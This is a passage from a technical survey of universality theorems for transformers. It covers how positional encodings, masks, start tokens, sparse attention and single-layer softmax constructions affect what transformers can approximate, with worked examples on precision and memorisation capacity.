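As before, the network rounds each token to the grid and reduces it to a single number $z_j=u^{\top}x_j$. Adding $j-1$ to every coordinate raises this number by $(j-1)(1+\delta^{-1}+\dots+\delta^{-d+1})$, and the increase from one position to the next is larger than the range of values for one position. For $d=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the numbers run from 0 to 9.9 for the first token, from 11 to 20.9 for the second and from 22 to 31.9 for the third. The numbers therefore increase along the sequence, so no two are equal, even if the same word occurs twice.

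The selective shifts then work as before, except that the sweep has to go through $n$ ranges of $\delta^{-d}$ values each. Division with remainder still recovers the sequence, because the numbers for each position run through $\delta^{-d}$ consecutive multiples of $\delta$. In the earlier example with $d=1$, $n=2$ and $\delta=1/4$, three inputs develop as follows:

| Rounded input | After adding $E$ | After the selective shifts |
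|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25) | (0, 1.25) | (5, 16.25) |
| (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 1) | (3.25, 10) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 13) |

The largest numbers, 16.25, 10 and 13, are all different. Without $E$, the first two inputs would have the same two ids in opposite orders, and the construction would ignore the third because it has repeated tokens. With $E$, the only inputs left uncontrolled are those near the boundaries between grid cells, which is why the theorem still concerns average error.

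Dropping equivariance costs layers. The table gives the counts for the earlier example of three two-dimensional tokens with $\delta=0.1$.

| Stage | Without $E$ | With $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | $d/\delta+d=22$ | $dn/\delta=60$ |
| Contextual mapping | $\delta^{-d}+1=101$ | $n\delta^{-d}+1=301$ |
| Outputs | about $n\delta^{-dn}/n!=500{,}000$ | about $n\delta^{-dn}=3{,}000{,}000$ |

The last stage has the most layers, so the network has $O(n(1/\delta)^{dn})$ layers. The factor $n!$ disappears because the target may now give unrelated outputs on different orderings of the same tokens.

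The idea does not depend on the selective shift. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures*, point out that a fixed $E$ extends any universality theorem for equivariant targets to all continuous targets. To see why, choose $E$ so that the tokens at different positions come from disjoint sets. A spacing of 2 instead of 1 keeps the intervals from touching. Given a target $f$, define a new function $F$ by

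$$F\big((X+E)P\big)=f(X)P$$

for every input $X$ and every permutation matrix $P$. This definition never contradicts itself, because each token's interval reveals its original position. The function $F$ is equivariant and extends continuously to all other inputs, so some network approximates it, and on inputs of the form $X+E$ that network approximates $f$. Cheng and colleagues state the result for average error, but the argument works just as well for worst-case error. The worst-case theorem of Alberti and colleagues for equivariant functions therefore extends to arbitrary continuous functions too.

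### Position inside the softmax

Absolute encodings tend to work poorly on sequences longer than those in training, because training hardly adjusts the vectors for late positions. Many later models use relative encodings instead, which leave the tokens unchanged and adjust the attention scores according to the distance between two positions. Google's language model T5, for example, learns one number for each distance and adds it to the score. Other models add terms that also depend on the tokens.

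Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, proved that transformers with such encodings cannot approximate every continuous function, however deep or wide they are. Their argument starts from a sequence in which every token is the same vector $x$. Let $a_{kj}$ be the attention weight of token $k$ for token $j$, computed with any positional terms in the scores. The head adds to token $j$ the vector

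$$\sum_k a_{kj}W_OW_Vx=\Big(\sum_k a_{kj}\Big)W_OW_Vx=W_OW_Vx.$$

The relative encoding can change the individual attention weights, but the softmax makes them sum to 1. Since every token is a copy of $x$, the weighted average is the same whatever the weights are, and every token receives the same update. The feed-forward layer and layer normalisation also apply the same function to each token, so the tokens remain identical after every block.

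Now let $d=1$ and take the constant target that maps every input to $(2M,0,\dots,0)$, for some $M>0$. On the all-zero input, the network must output the same number $c$ at every position, so its squared error is

$$(2M-c)^2+(n-1)c^2\ \ge\ 4M^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\ >\ M^2.$$

The best choice is $c=2M/n$. With $M=1$ and three tokens, the target is $(2,0,0)$, the best output is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, and the error is 1.63. Increasing $M$ makes the error as large as desired, but only because the target grows too. Relative to the target's size, $2M$, the smallest possible error is $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. This is 82 percent for three tokens and over 99 percent for 128, so for long sequences the network is barely more accurate than one that outputs zero.

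The target function is simple. With an absolute encoding and disjoint intervals, a network can approximate it without attention, because a feed-forward layer only has to return $2M$ on the first interval and 0 on the others.

Whether a positional encoding suffices depends on where position enters the network, not on whether the encoding is absolute or relative. Luo and colleagues allow the positional term in the attention scores to be any function of the input and the positions, so their proof that relative encodings can fail also covers absolute positions that appear only in the scores. In their survey, Abbasi and Hooshmand attribute the failure to translation invariance, which they say prevents the network from distinguishing absolute positions. But the proof needs only attention weights that sum to 1 and values that do not depend on position, not translation invariance.

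### Worst-case failure and average error

The theorem of Luo and colleagues concerns worst-case error. Sequences of identical tokens form a $d$-dimensional subset of a $dn$-dimensional space, so for $n\ge2$ they have measure zero. A network is continuous, so its error is also large on nearby sequences, but steeper networks can make this region smaller, so the theorem does not rule out a small average error.

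Transformers with relative encodings can make the average error as small as desired, at least when $d\ge2$. This follows from a theorem of Cheng and colleagues about transformers that have no positional encoding and use sparse attention, in which each token attends only to certain positions. A deep enough network of this kind approximates every continuous function in average error if information can travel from any position to any other over several layers, and if every reordering of the positions except the identity alters at least one of the attention patterns.

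The theorem applies to relative encodings if the layers alternate between two patterns. In the first, each token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, and in the second, to itself and all later ones. Together they let information travel in both directions, and any nontrivial reordering of the tokens changes the first pattern because the tokens attend to $1,2,\dots,n$ tokens respectively. T5's encoding can approximate both patterns arbitrarily well on bounded inputs by adding a very negative number to the scores for one direction. Transformers with T5's encoding are therefore universal in average error, but not in worst-case error.

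When tokens differ, their averages carry information about position, since the average of the first three tokens usually differs from the average of the first four. If all tokens are equal, so are all the averages. The failure still matters for text because a prompt may repeat a single word many times, and a network of this kind cannot number the repetitions.

### What a start token changes

The counterexample also disappears if the sequence begins with a special marker. Suppose the marker has a coordinate equal to 1 and every other token has 0 there. Consider a head with a causal mask whose scores are all equal. Token $j$ then divides its attention equally among the marker and the first $j$ tokens. If the head reads the marker's coordinate, it returns

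$$\frac{1}{j+1}.$$

On a sequence of identical tokens, the outputs are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. A feed-forward layer can convert these numbers to $0,1,2,\dots$ and add them to the other coordinates, which recreates the matrix $E$ of Yun and colleagues. T5's encoding does the same without a mask by suppressing the scores of later tokens. The universality theorems for absolute encodings then apply to the sequence with the marker included as an extra token.

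The marker alone is not sufficient. Without a mask or positional encoding, the network is still equivariant. Swapping two identical tokens after the marker leaves the input unchanged, so their outputs must be equal. A relative encoding or a mask alone is not sufficient either, as the argument about identical tokens shows, but adding the marker to either one works. Many language models begin every input with such a marker, so the counterexample does not apply to them.

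### Causal masks and rotary encodings

A causal mask breaks permutation equivariance, but it cannot separate identical tokens. In the example from the first section, the masked head maps $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ because averaging two ones at the second token gives the same result as averaging a single one at the first.

Rotary encodings, known as RoPE, have the same limitation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a general definition. Before the head computes a score, it rotates the first two entries of the query and key at position $i$ by an angle $i\omega_1$, the next two by $i\omega_2$, and so on. Writing $R_\theta$ for a rotation by $\theta$, the contribution of one pair of entries to the score of token $j$ for token $i$ is

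$$\langle R_{i\omega}q,\;R_{j\omega}k\rangle=\langle q,\;R_{(j-i)\omega}k\rangle,$$

up to a constant factor. For fixed $q$ and $k$, the score depends only on the distance between the positions. The head does not rotate the values, and its weights still sum to 1, so a sequence of identical tokens stays identical.

Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, make this precise for causal transformers. Their result covers rotary encodings as well as ALiBi, a relative encoding that lowers scores in proportion to distance. The target is a clock that outputs $i/n$ at position $i$, whatever the tokens are. On identical tokens the network outputs a constant $b$. Since the clock starts at $1/n$ and ends at 1, the worst error is at least

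$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

The constant $b=(1+1/n)/2$ attains this bound. For three tokens, the clock's values are ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the best constant, ⅔, has a maximum error of ⅓. Over all lengths, the largest error is at least ½. The bound holds even if each length has its own network, built with knowledge of $n$, and even if attention weights are negative, provided they sum to 1. Furuya and colleagues exclude start tokens, position-dependent values and unnormalised sums from the theorem. The obstruction disappears if each token has $i/n$ as an extra coordinate.

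As with T5's encoding, universality still holds in average error for $d\ge2$, provided that queries and keys have bias terms and one pair of entries rotates by less than half a circle over the whole sequence. The biases can make the attention score independent of the tokens and highest for the next position. Scaling up the scores then makes the head copy the next token or, at the last position, the token already there. Another layer can copy the previous token in the same way. These two attention patterns also satisfy the conditions of Cheng and colleagues, which gives the result.

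*Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) uses absolute encodings to prove universality for prefixes from a finite vocabulary. The proof requires the positional vectors to generate a dense set of score functions. RoPE's rotations act on separate two-dimensional planes and do not generate such a set, so the method does not directly apply to RoPE. This does not prove that RoPE fails in that setting.

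Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, study which sets of strings a finite-precision transformer can recognise at every length. If all of RoPE's rotations are periodic, these are exactly the sets definable in a temporal logic that can refer to the past and to positions modulo a fixed number. One example is the set of strings of even length. For conventional RoPE, whose angles never repeat, they find only a limited ability to look back a fixed distance, which depends on the precision. In their experiments, periodic rotations generalised to longer strings on tasks with such modular conditions, whereas conventional RoPE acted more like a preference for nearby tokens.

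This does not contradict the argument about identical tokens. To recognise even length, a network has to treat "aa" and "aaa" differently, which is impossible with exact arithmetic, no start marker and attention weights that sum to 1. A positive result must relax one of these conditions, for example by adding a start marker or rounding the attention weights.

Feedback can also separate identical tokens. In *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026), a causal attention layer also takes its own outputs at earlier positions as input. The first position has no earlier outputs, so its feedback weights sum to 0 instead of 1. Suppose the ordinary attention output is 1 everywhere, and each position adds half the average of all earlier outputs. The first four outputs are then 1, 1.5, 1.625 and 1.6875, so position affects the output even though the input is constant.

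### Multiplying attention by a Toeplitz matrix

Luo and colleagues also asked what attention needs for universality when position does not enter through the tokens. They write an attention layer with a general weight matrix $A(X)$, whose row $i$ contains the weights that token $i$ gives to all tokens, and they give two sufficient conditions:

1. The attentive condition requires that $A$ can reproduce ordinary softmax attention with one-number queries and keys and an adjustable threshold. This is the kind of head that the selective shift uses.
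2. The position-aware condition requires that, for some choice of parameters, the rows of $A(X)$ have sums $v_1,\dots,v_n$ that are all different and do not depend on $X$.

The second condition removes the obstruction. If a head has the constant value $c$ for every token, it adds $cv_i$ to token $i$, and a large enough $c$ separates the positions as widely as the proof requires. Ordinary softmax attention fails the condition because every row of its attention matrix sums to 1.

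To satisfy both conditions, Luo and colleagues multiply the softmax weights entry by entry with a learned matrix $C$:

$$A(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\big[QK^{\top}+B\big]\odot C.$$

Here the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, $B$ is any of the usual relative encodings, and $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The matrix $C$ is Toeplitz, meaning its entries depend only on the offset between two positions, so it has $2n-1$ free entries instead of $n^2$. If they are all 1, the layer reduces to ordinary attention with a relative encoding, which can satisfy the attentive condition.

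For the position-aware condition, set all scores to zero, so that every softmax weight is $1/n$. Let $C$ contain ones on and above the diagonal and zeros below it. Token $i$ then keeps only the weights for itself and later tokens, and the row sums are

$$1,\ \frac{n-1}{n},\ \dots,\ \frac1n.$$

For four tokens they are 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. The entries of $C$ depend only on distance, but the sequence has an end, so a token's position can be determined from the number of tokens between it and the end. The softmax normally removes this information by rescaling the weights, and $C$ restores it. Removing the softmax denominator would also lift the restriction, but Luo and colleagues report that this makes training unstable.

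The new attention differs from ordinary relative encodings in worst-case error, but the two theorems alone do not establish this. The universality theorem for the new attention concerns average error, in which ordinary relative encodings can also be universal, while the negative theorem concerns worst-case error. One layer of the new attention with constant values can add a fixed, distinct vector at each position, as an absolute encoding does. Later layers can set $C$ to all ones and act as an ordinary transformer. The worst-case theorems for absolute encodings therefore also apply to the new architecture, whereas the counterexample shows that they fail for ordinary relative encodings.

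### The experiments

Luo and colleagues tested the new attention on two artificial tasks with random sequences of 128 tokens. In Position Identification, the network has to output the position of each token, so the correct answer is always $(1,2,\dots,128)$. In Even Token Prediction, it has to copy the tokens from the even positions into the first half of the output and fill the second half with an end-of-sentence symbol:

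$$(w_1,\dots,w_n)\mapsto(w_2,w_4,\dots,w_n,\mathrm{end},\dots,\mathrm{end}).$$

They compared a transformer without positional encoding, one with T5's relative encoding, and one with T5's encoding and the matrix $C$. Each had 3 layers, 12 heads and tokens of dimension 768, and was trained for 40,000 steps with vocabularies of 10, 1,000 and 10,000 words. The network with $C$ reached 100 percent accuracy on both tasks at every vocabulary size, while the other two stayed below 60 percent. On Position Identification with 256 and 512 tokens, the network with $C$ again reached 100 percent, and the others did worse as the sequences grew longer.

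These results are only indirectly linked to the theorem that Luo and colleagues take them to support. The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable on sequences of identical tokens, but with a vocabulary of ten words, only 10 of the $10^{128}$ possible sequences are of this kind. The low scores on random sequences reflect what networks of this size learned in 40,000 steps, not what relative encodings can represent. The experiment also did not include a network with absolute encodings, so it does not show whether $C$ has any advantage over simply adding $E$.

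After a million training steps on BERT's masked-word task, the validation loss was 1.94 with T5's relative encoding alone, 1.86 with absolute and relative encodings together, and 1.87 with the relative encoding and $C$. Adding $C$ thus helped almost as much as adding an absolute encoding, as one would expect if both supply the same missing information.

The gains in next-word prediction were smaller. In Transformer-XL, a language model with relative encodings and 151 million parameters, $C$ added only about 4,000 parameters and lowered test perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 24.0 to 23.2. The method also helped a transformer that predicts molecular properties from graphs, using relative encodings based on the shortest path between two atoms. On a benchmark of 12,000 molecules, its mean absolute error fell from 0.122 to 0.086. The atoms in a graph have no first or last position, so this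 improvement cannot come from recovering a place in a sequence.

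## One softmax attention layer between two feed-forward networks

In their 2023 paper, Kajitsuka and Sato proved that one attention layer with a single head is enough for universality if one feed-forward network comes before it and another after it. For every continuous, permutation equivariant function $f$ on a compact domain, every $p$ with $1\le p<\infty$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, they construct a network

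$$g=\mathrm{FF}_2\circ\mathrm{Attn}\circ\mathrm{FF}_1$$

with $d_p(f,g)<\varepsilon$. The head size can be 1, and the query, key and value matrices all have rank one, so the head reads a single number from each token. As in the deep construction of Yun and colleagues, the attention layer computes a contextual mapping, and the last feed-forward network turns context ids into outputs.

### One attention layer per token

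Kim and colleagues construct a contextual mapping in which the number of attention layers is proportional to $n$. The mapping first reduces each token to a number and then works in rounds. In each round, a head with a steep softmax copies the largest number to every token. A feed-forward layer then sets each token's own number to zero if it equals this maximum. It also multiplies the maximum by a fixed weight and adds the product to a running total that every token carries.

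For the numbers $(5,1,3)$ and the weights 1, 10 and 100, the rounds extract 5, then 3, then 1, and the total is $5+30+100=135$. Any other set of three different digits gives a different total. Kim and colleagues show that suitable weights exist for any $N$ sequences. Each round takes two transformer blocks, one of which has its attention set to zero, so only $n$ of the construction's $2n$ blocks use attention.

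Yun et al. and Kim et al. both use softmax to approximate hardmax. Kajitsuka and Sato show that a proof with one attention layer cannot rely on this approximation if attention must act on the raw tokens.

### What one hardmax layer cannot distinguish

Their Theorem 1 says that a single layer of hardmax attention cannot be a contextual mapping, however many heads it has. Consider tokens of one number each and the sequences

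$$(1,2,5,6)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1,3,4,6).$$

In any head, the score of token $k$ for token $j$ is $c\,x_kx_j$, where the constant $c$ depends on the weights. The scores for the token 1 are therefore $c$ times the tokens. If $c>0$, the hardmax selects 6, and if $c<0$, it selects 1. If $c=0$, all scores tie and the head returns the average, which is 3.5 in both sequences. Every head therefore gives the token 1 the same update in both sequences, but a contextual mapping must give it two different ids. The argument also works in higher dimensions if all tokens are multiples of one vector. Biases in the queries and keys do not help, because the scores still rise or fall steadily with $x_k$.

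Kajitsuka and Sato use a simpler pair of three-token sequences that differ only in the middle token. They overlook the case of tied scores, in which these two sequences have different averages. The theorem still holds, because the four-token sequences above have equal averages in that case too.

The theorem covers the attention layer alone, and putting a feed-forward network in front of it changes the result. Suppose this network maps each number $a$ to $2^a$. The sequences become $(2,4,32,64)$ and $(2,8,16,64)$, with averages 25.5 and 22.5, so a hardmax head with zero scores can distinguish them. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) rely on this kind of averaging and point out that hardmax can perform it. A single hardmax layer is therefore enough in the arrangement $\mathrm{FF}_2\circ\mathrm{Attn}\circ\mathrm{FF}_1$. The first network in the 2023 construction only rounds the tokens, so the softmax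 has to identify the sequence.

### The Boltzmann operator

With rank-one matrices, the head sees each token $x_k$ only through its projection $v^{\top}x_k$ onto some direction $v$. The score of token $k$ for a token $t$ is

$$a_k=c\,(v^{\top}x_k)(v^{\top}t),$$

and the head returns the average of the projections $v^{\top}x_k$ with the softmax of these scores as weights. Since $v^{\top}x_k$ equals $a_k$ divided by $c\,v^{\top}t$, the head's output at $t$ is

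$$\frac{\mathrm{boltz}(a)}{c\,v^{\top}t},\qquad \mathrm{boltz}(a)=\frac{\sum_k a_ke^{a_k}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

The Boltzmann operator $\mathrm{boltz}$ maps a list to its softmax-weighted average. If $t$ occurs in two sequences, the divisor is the same in both. The head therefore has different outputs at $t$ for the two sequences exactly when $\mathrm{boltz}$ takes different values on their lists of scores.

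The softmax-weighted average of a list depends on every entry, whereas the maximum depends only on the largest. Kajitsuka and Sato compare the lists $(8,6,5)$ and $(8,3,1)$, which both have maximum 8. The first list has softmax weights 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and its average is 7.646. In the second, the top entry has weight 0.992 and the average is 7.960. The second list's lower entries are smaller, yet its average is larger. When an entry is lowered, its smaller value pulls the average down, but its smaller weight pushes the average up. The second effect is stronger once the entry is more than $\log n+1$ below the maximum.

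Closer to the maximum, the two effects can cancel. The lists $(8,\,7.5)$ and $(8,\,5.491)$ both have an average of about 7.811. To rule out such coincidences, Kajitsuka and Sato require that different scores lie more than $2\log n+3$ apart, which is 5.2 for lists of three. The following lists have gaps of at least 6:

| List | Maximum | Softmax-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| (18, 12, 6) | 18 | 17.98509 |
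| (18, 12, 0) | 18 | 17.98516 |
| (18, 6, 0) | 18 | 17.99993 |
| (12, 6, 0) | 12 | 11.98509 |

All four averages differ, but the first two lists, which share their two largest entries, differ by only 0.00007.

The proof sorts both lists in decreasing order and compares them at the first place where they differ, which is the second place for $(18,12,6)$ and $(18,6,0)$. Removing the last entry of the first list can only raise its average, so it is at most the average for $(18,12)$, which is 17.98516. Raising the last entry of the second list to 6 can only lower its average, so it is at least the average for $(18,6,6)$, which is 17.99985. The two entries of 6 have the same total weight as one entry of $6+\log 2\approx6.7$, still far below 12. The required gap ensures that even $n$ equal smaller entries have less total weight than the one larger entry.

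If no entry is larger than $r$ in absolute value, the averages of two different lists differ by more than

$$(\log n)^2e^{-2r}.$$

For the lists in the table, with $r=18$, the formula gives $2.8\times10^{-16}$, much less than the actual 0.00007. The bound is conservative, but the decay is exponential because entries far below the maximum affect the average only through their exponentially small weights.

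### The contextual mapping in one layer

Theorem 2 of Kajitsuka and Sato turns this into a statement about attention. It concerns $N$ sequences of length $n$ whose tokens come from a finite vocabulary $\mathcal V$, and it assumes the following:

1. No token occurs twice in the same sequence.
2. Every token has a norm between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, with $r_{\min}>0$.
3. Different tokens lie more than a distance $\Delta$ apart.

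Then one softmax head with rank-one query, key and value matrices is a contextual mapping for these sequences. As before, reorderings of the same tokens count as one sequence.

The skip connection does part of the work. The proof chooses the weights so that the head moves a token by less than $\Delta/4$. Two different tokens therefore stay at least $\Delta/2$ apart, whatever sequences they come from. If the same token occurs in two different sequences, the skip term is the same in both and the Boltzmann operator has to separate them. It guarantees a distance of at least

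$$\gamma=\frac{2(\log n)^2\,\Delta^2\,r_{\min}}{K\,r_{\max}^2}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{K\,r_{\max}^2}{4\,\Delta\,r_{\min}}\Big),\qquad K=(|\mathcal V|+1)^4\,(2\log n+3)\,\pi d.$$

The fourth power comes from projecting the tokens onto a line. Some tokens may land close together, but a lemma guarantees a direction in which distances shrink by at most a factor of order $|\mathcal V|^2\sqrt d$. Both the key and the query use this projection, so the proof must scale up the scores by the square of that factor to keep them $2\log n+3$ apart, and these large scores make the exponential tiny.

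### The precision that the ids require

As an example, let the vocabulary consist of the ten unit vectors in ten dimensions, and let the sequences have three tokens. All norms are 1 and all distances are $\sqrt2$, so $K$ is about 2.39 million and the guaranteed separation is

$$\gamma\approx10^{-183{,}533}.$$

*On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) gives the smallest positive number in a floating-point format with $p$ mantissa bits and $q$ exponent bits as $2^{\,2-2^{q-1}-p}$. For double precision, where $p=52$ and $q=11$, this is $2^{-1074}$, or about $4.9\times10^{-324}$. No other choice of ten tokens brings the guarantee into this range, because the exponential factor in $\gamma$ is always below $10^{-10{,}900}$. The spacing between doubles is an even stricter limit, because the ids are about as large as the tokens, and doubles just above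 1 are $2.2\times10^{-16}$ apart.

Since $\gamma$ is only a lower bound, the actual ids could lie much further apart, but with the proof's weights the layer still fails in double precision. For at least one of the ten unit vectors, these weights put the scores of different tokens at least 390 apart. The second-highest score then gets a weight below $10^{-169}$, so its contribution is too small to change the top token's value in double precision. For that token, the head returns exactly what hardmax would and ignores the rest of the sequence.

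A single attention layer does not need this much precision. If the first feed-forward network sends the ten tokens to $1,2,4,\dots,512$ and the head takes a plain average, any two different sets of three tokens have averages at least ⅓ apart. The deeper constructions also need much less precision. In Kim and colleagues' contextual mapping, the number of bits per weight grows only logarithmically with $N$ and $n$. In the earlier example with three two-dimensional tokens and $\delta=0.1$, Yun and colleagues' ids go up to about $10^{15}$ in steps of 0.1, which takes about 16 digits.

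Higher-rank matrices do not improve the guarantee much. A lemma in *Universal Approximation of Visual Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) covers weight matrices of any rank and gives a separation of about $10^{-168{,}700}$ for the ten unit vectors. Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets*, describe the exponentially small separation as the drawback of using one layer, and their own network has $n$ attention layers. Kajitsuka and Sato noted in 2024 that the one-layer memorisation results they reviewed, including their own, either assume infinite precision or do not count the bits.

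Finite precision does not rule out universality for transformers in general. Park and colleagues prove that transformers with any number of layers, computing entirely in floating-point arithmetic, can represent every permutation equivariant function between floating-point sequences, provided the sequences are not too long. The result fails for long sequences because repeatedly adding the same number can stop changing the sum. In half precision, for example, a sum that grows by repeatedly adding 1 stops at 2,048, since 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. A softmax denominator can stop growing in the same way.

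### From memorisation to approximation

Theorem 2 applies to finitely many sequences, but a continuous function has infinitely many inputs. Rounding the inputs to a grid, as in the deep construction, leaves finitely many sequences, so the network only has to memorise one output for each.

The first feed-forward network rounds the tokens to the grid. It needs only one hidden layer, because a sum of steep ReLU ramps forms a staircase, with two hidden units per step. In the example with $d=2$ and a grid width of 0.1, this takes about 40 hidden units, whereas the deep construction used 22 layers. The grid's 100 different tokens form 161,700 sets of three. The attention layer gives each token in each set its own id, 485,100 in total, and the second feed-forward network maps each id to the right output.

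Kajitsuka and Sato show that $4(s+d)+d(2nN+d)$ weights are enough to memorise $N$ sequences, where $s$ is the head size. For $s=1$ and the 161,700 sets, this is about 1.94 million weights, a tenth of the count for the deep construction. Only 12 of them are in the attention layer. This construction also needs very high precision. The guaranteed separation between ids for this grid is about $10^{-74{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and the second feed-forward network would need enormous weights to distinguish ids that close.

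The published proof describes the two feed-forward networks only roughly, and two of its formulas sum over all tokens, which a token-wise network cannot do. Both problems are easy to fix on a compact domain. The first network only needs to compute the staircase, which acts on each coordinate separately. The second can project each id onto a line on which all ids stay distinct, then apply a piecewise linear function of one variable. Its outputs stay bounded between the ids, so inputs that fall on the ramps of the staircase add little to the average error.

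The construction also does not handle grid sequences with repeated tokens, so the theorem concerns average error, like Yun and colleagues' theorem. Kajitsuka and Sato leave open whether a transformer with one attention layer is still universal without the rounding network in front.

### Positional encodings and masks

To drop the equivariance condition, Kajitsuka and Sato add $2jr_{\max}$ to every coordinate of token $j$. This separates the positions, as the matrix $E$ of Yun and colleagues does. Theorem 2 then applies to arbitrary sequences, including those with repeated words. With the same rounding as before, one attention layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain, as measured by average error.

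The encoding makes the separation even smaller, because a word now counts as a different token at each position. Ten words in three positions make 30 tokens, and the factor $(|\mathcal V|+1)^4$ grows from 14,641 to 923,521. In floating-point arithmetic, adding a positional vector can also merge two different tokens, because the sums are rounded. Park and colleagues prove that every nontrivial encoding of this kind can reduce what a floating-point transformer can represent.

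With a causal mask, the Boltzmann operator has to distinguish lists of different lengths. The Boltzmann averages of $(18,12)$ and $(18,12,0)$, for example, differ by about 0.0000003. Kajitsuka and Sato sketch the causal case, and *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a lemma for it.

### Memorisation results and experiments

The contextual mapping also shows how many weights a transformer needs to memorise $N$ sequences of length $n$. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, study attention without a contextual mapping. They show that, for linearly independent inputs, one layer with $H$ heads can memorise on the order of $Hn$ examples, with one output per sequence. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) criticises the limits that such results place on context length and improves the capacity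 of a single attention layer.

The table compares these results, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Active attention layers | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | $n$ | $d+n+\sqrt{nN}$ | one per token |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 1 | $d^2N/n$ | one per sequence |
| Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023 | 1 | $dnN+d^2$ | one per token |
| Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024 | 1 | $d+\sqrt{nN}$ | one per token |

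The square roots require feed-forward networks that become deeper and more precise as $N$ grows. For a fixed depth and precision, Kim and colleagues' theory predicts that the required network size grows linearly with $N$. In their experiments, they trained six-layer transformers of various widths on up to 14,000 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in news text, and on up to 50,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. The size of the smallest network with a training error below 0.005 grew almost in proportion to the number of examples.

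Kajitsuka and Sato also trained transformers with rank-one attention on CoNLL-2003. The one-layer network labelled 98.7 percent of the training words correctly after 800 epochs. Networks with three and six layers learned much faster, so they suggested that depth mainly helps training. The experiment is weak evidence for the contextual mapping, because most words in news text are not names and a network that processed each word separately could also score highly. Kajitsuka and Sato did not train such a network for comparison.

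## How little mixing between tokens is enough

In full attention, each head computes a score from every token to every token, so a sequence of $n$ tokens needs $n^2$ scores per head, or about 16.8 million for 4,096 tokens. Engineers have therefore designed layers that need less computation because they skip most of the scores or replace the softmax. In *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020) adapted the deep construction of 2019 to attention with most of its connections removed. Cheng and colleagues looked for a property that one can check for any mixing layer, instead of giving an explicit construction.

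### Sparse attention patterns

A sparsity pattern gives each token $k$ a set $\mathcal A_k$ of tokens to which it may attend. The head computes scores only for tokens in $\mathcal A_k$, and its softmax runs over those scores alone. The layers may cycle through several patterns. Yun and colleagues prove universality under three conditions:

1. Every token attends to itself.
2. Some ordering $\gamma(1),\dots,\gamma(n)$ of the tokens forms a chain, in which each token attends directly to the one before it in at least one of the patterns.
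3. After some finite number $s$ of layers, every token has received information from every other, directly or through intermediate tokens.

The conclusion is the same as for full attention with a positional encoding, and the blocks are the same size.

Every universality theorem needs the third condition. If token 1 attends only to itself and token 2 attends to both, as under a causal mask, the first output cannot depend on the second input. The proof uses the other two conditions, but universality does not require them.

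Suppose six tokens form a chain, in which each attends only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Token 1 receives information from token 2 in the first layer, from token 3 in the second and from token 6 in the fifth. If one token is instead a hub that attends to all six, and the others attend only to themselves and the hub, the number of connections is the same, but every token receives information from all the others within two layers. The hub gathers the information in the first layer and passes it on in the second.

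| Pattern | Connections | $n=6$ | $n=4{,}096$ | Layers to connect all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | $n^2$ | 36 | 16,777,216 | 1 |
| Window, one neighbour on each side | $3n-2$ | 16 | 12,286 | $n-1$ |
| Hub only | $3n-2$ | 16 | 12,286 | 2 |
| Hub and a ring of neighbours | $5n-4$ | 26 | 20,476 | 2 |

The hub-only pattern fails the second condition because a chain would have to pass through the hub between any two other tokens, and it can visit the hub only once. The Star-Transformer, an earlier design, avoids this problem by also connecting the other tokens in a ring, as in the last row.

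*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar theorem that does cover the hub alone. Its model, BigBird, combines a sliding window, a few random connections per token and some hub tokens. The theorem adds one extra token to the sequence as a hub and discards it at the end. Transformers with any attention pattern that includes the connections to and from this hub are then universal in average error, again with a positional encoding, so the theorem doesn't require the window or the random connections.

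The softmax can also be replaced. The proof of Yun and colleagues works for any rule that turns scores into weights summing to 1 and approaches hardmax as the scores grow. One such rule keeps only the $k$ highest scores and applies softmax to them. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) shows that networks with this kind of attention can approximate full-attention transformers, but adds that this does not guarantee equal performance in practice.

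### Passing the sequence along a chain

The selective shift of the 2019 proof raises one token at a time by a multiple of the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in the sequence. With a sparse pattern, a token may attend to neither of the tokens that hold these numbers. Yun and colleagues choose the positional encoding so that the token being shifted always attends to both. They add $n-1$ to every entry of token $\gamma(1)$ and $i-2$ to every entry of token $\gamma(i)$ for $i\ge2$, so that $\gamma(1)$ has the largest number and $\gamma(2)$ the smallest.

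Token $\gamma(2)$ attends to itself and to $\gamma(1)$, so its shift is the same as with full attention. The shift makes $\gamma(2)$ the largest token and leaves $\gamma(3)$ as the smallest. Since $\gamma(3)$ attends to $\gamma(2)$, its attention also covers both the smallest and the largest token, and the process continues along the chain.

Take $d=1$, a grid width of ¼ and the rounded sequence $(0.25,\,0.5,\,0)$, with the window pattern and the natural order. Adding the encoding gives $(2.25,\,0.5,\,1)$. The shifts multiply the difference by 4:

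$$0.5+4(2.25-0.5)=7.5,\qquad 1+4(7.5-1)=27.$$

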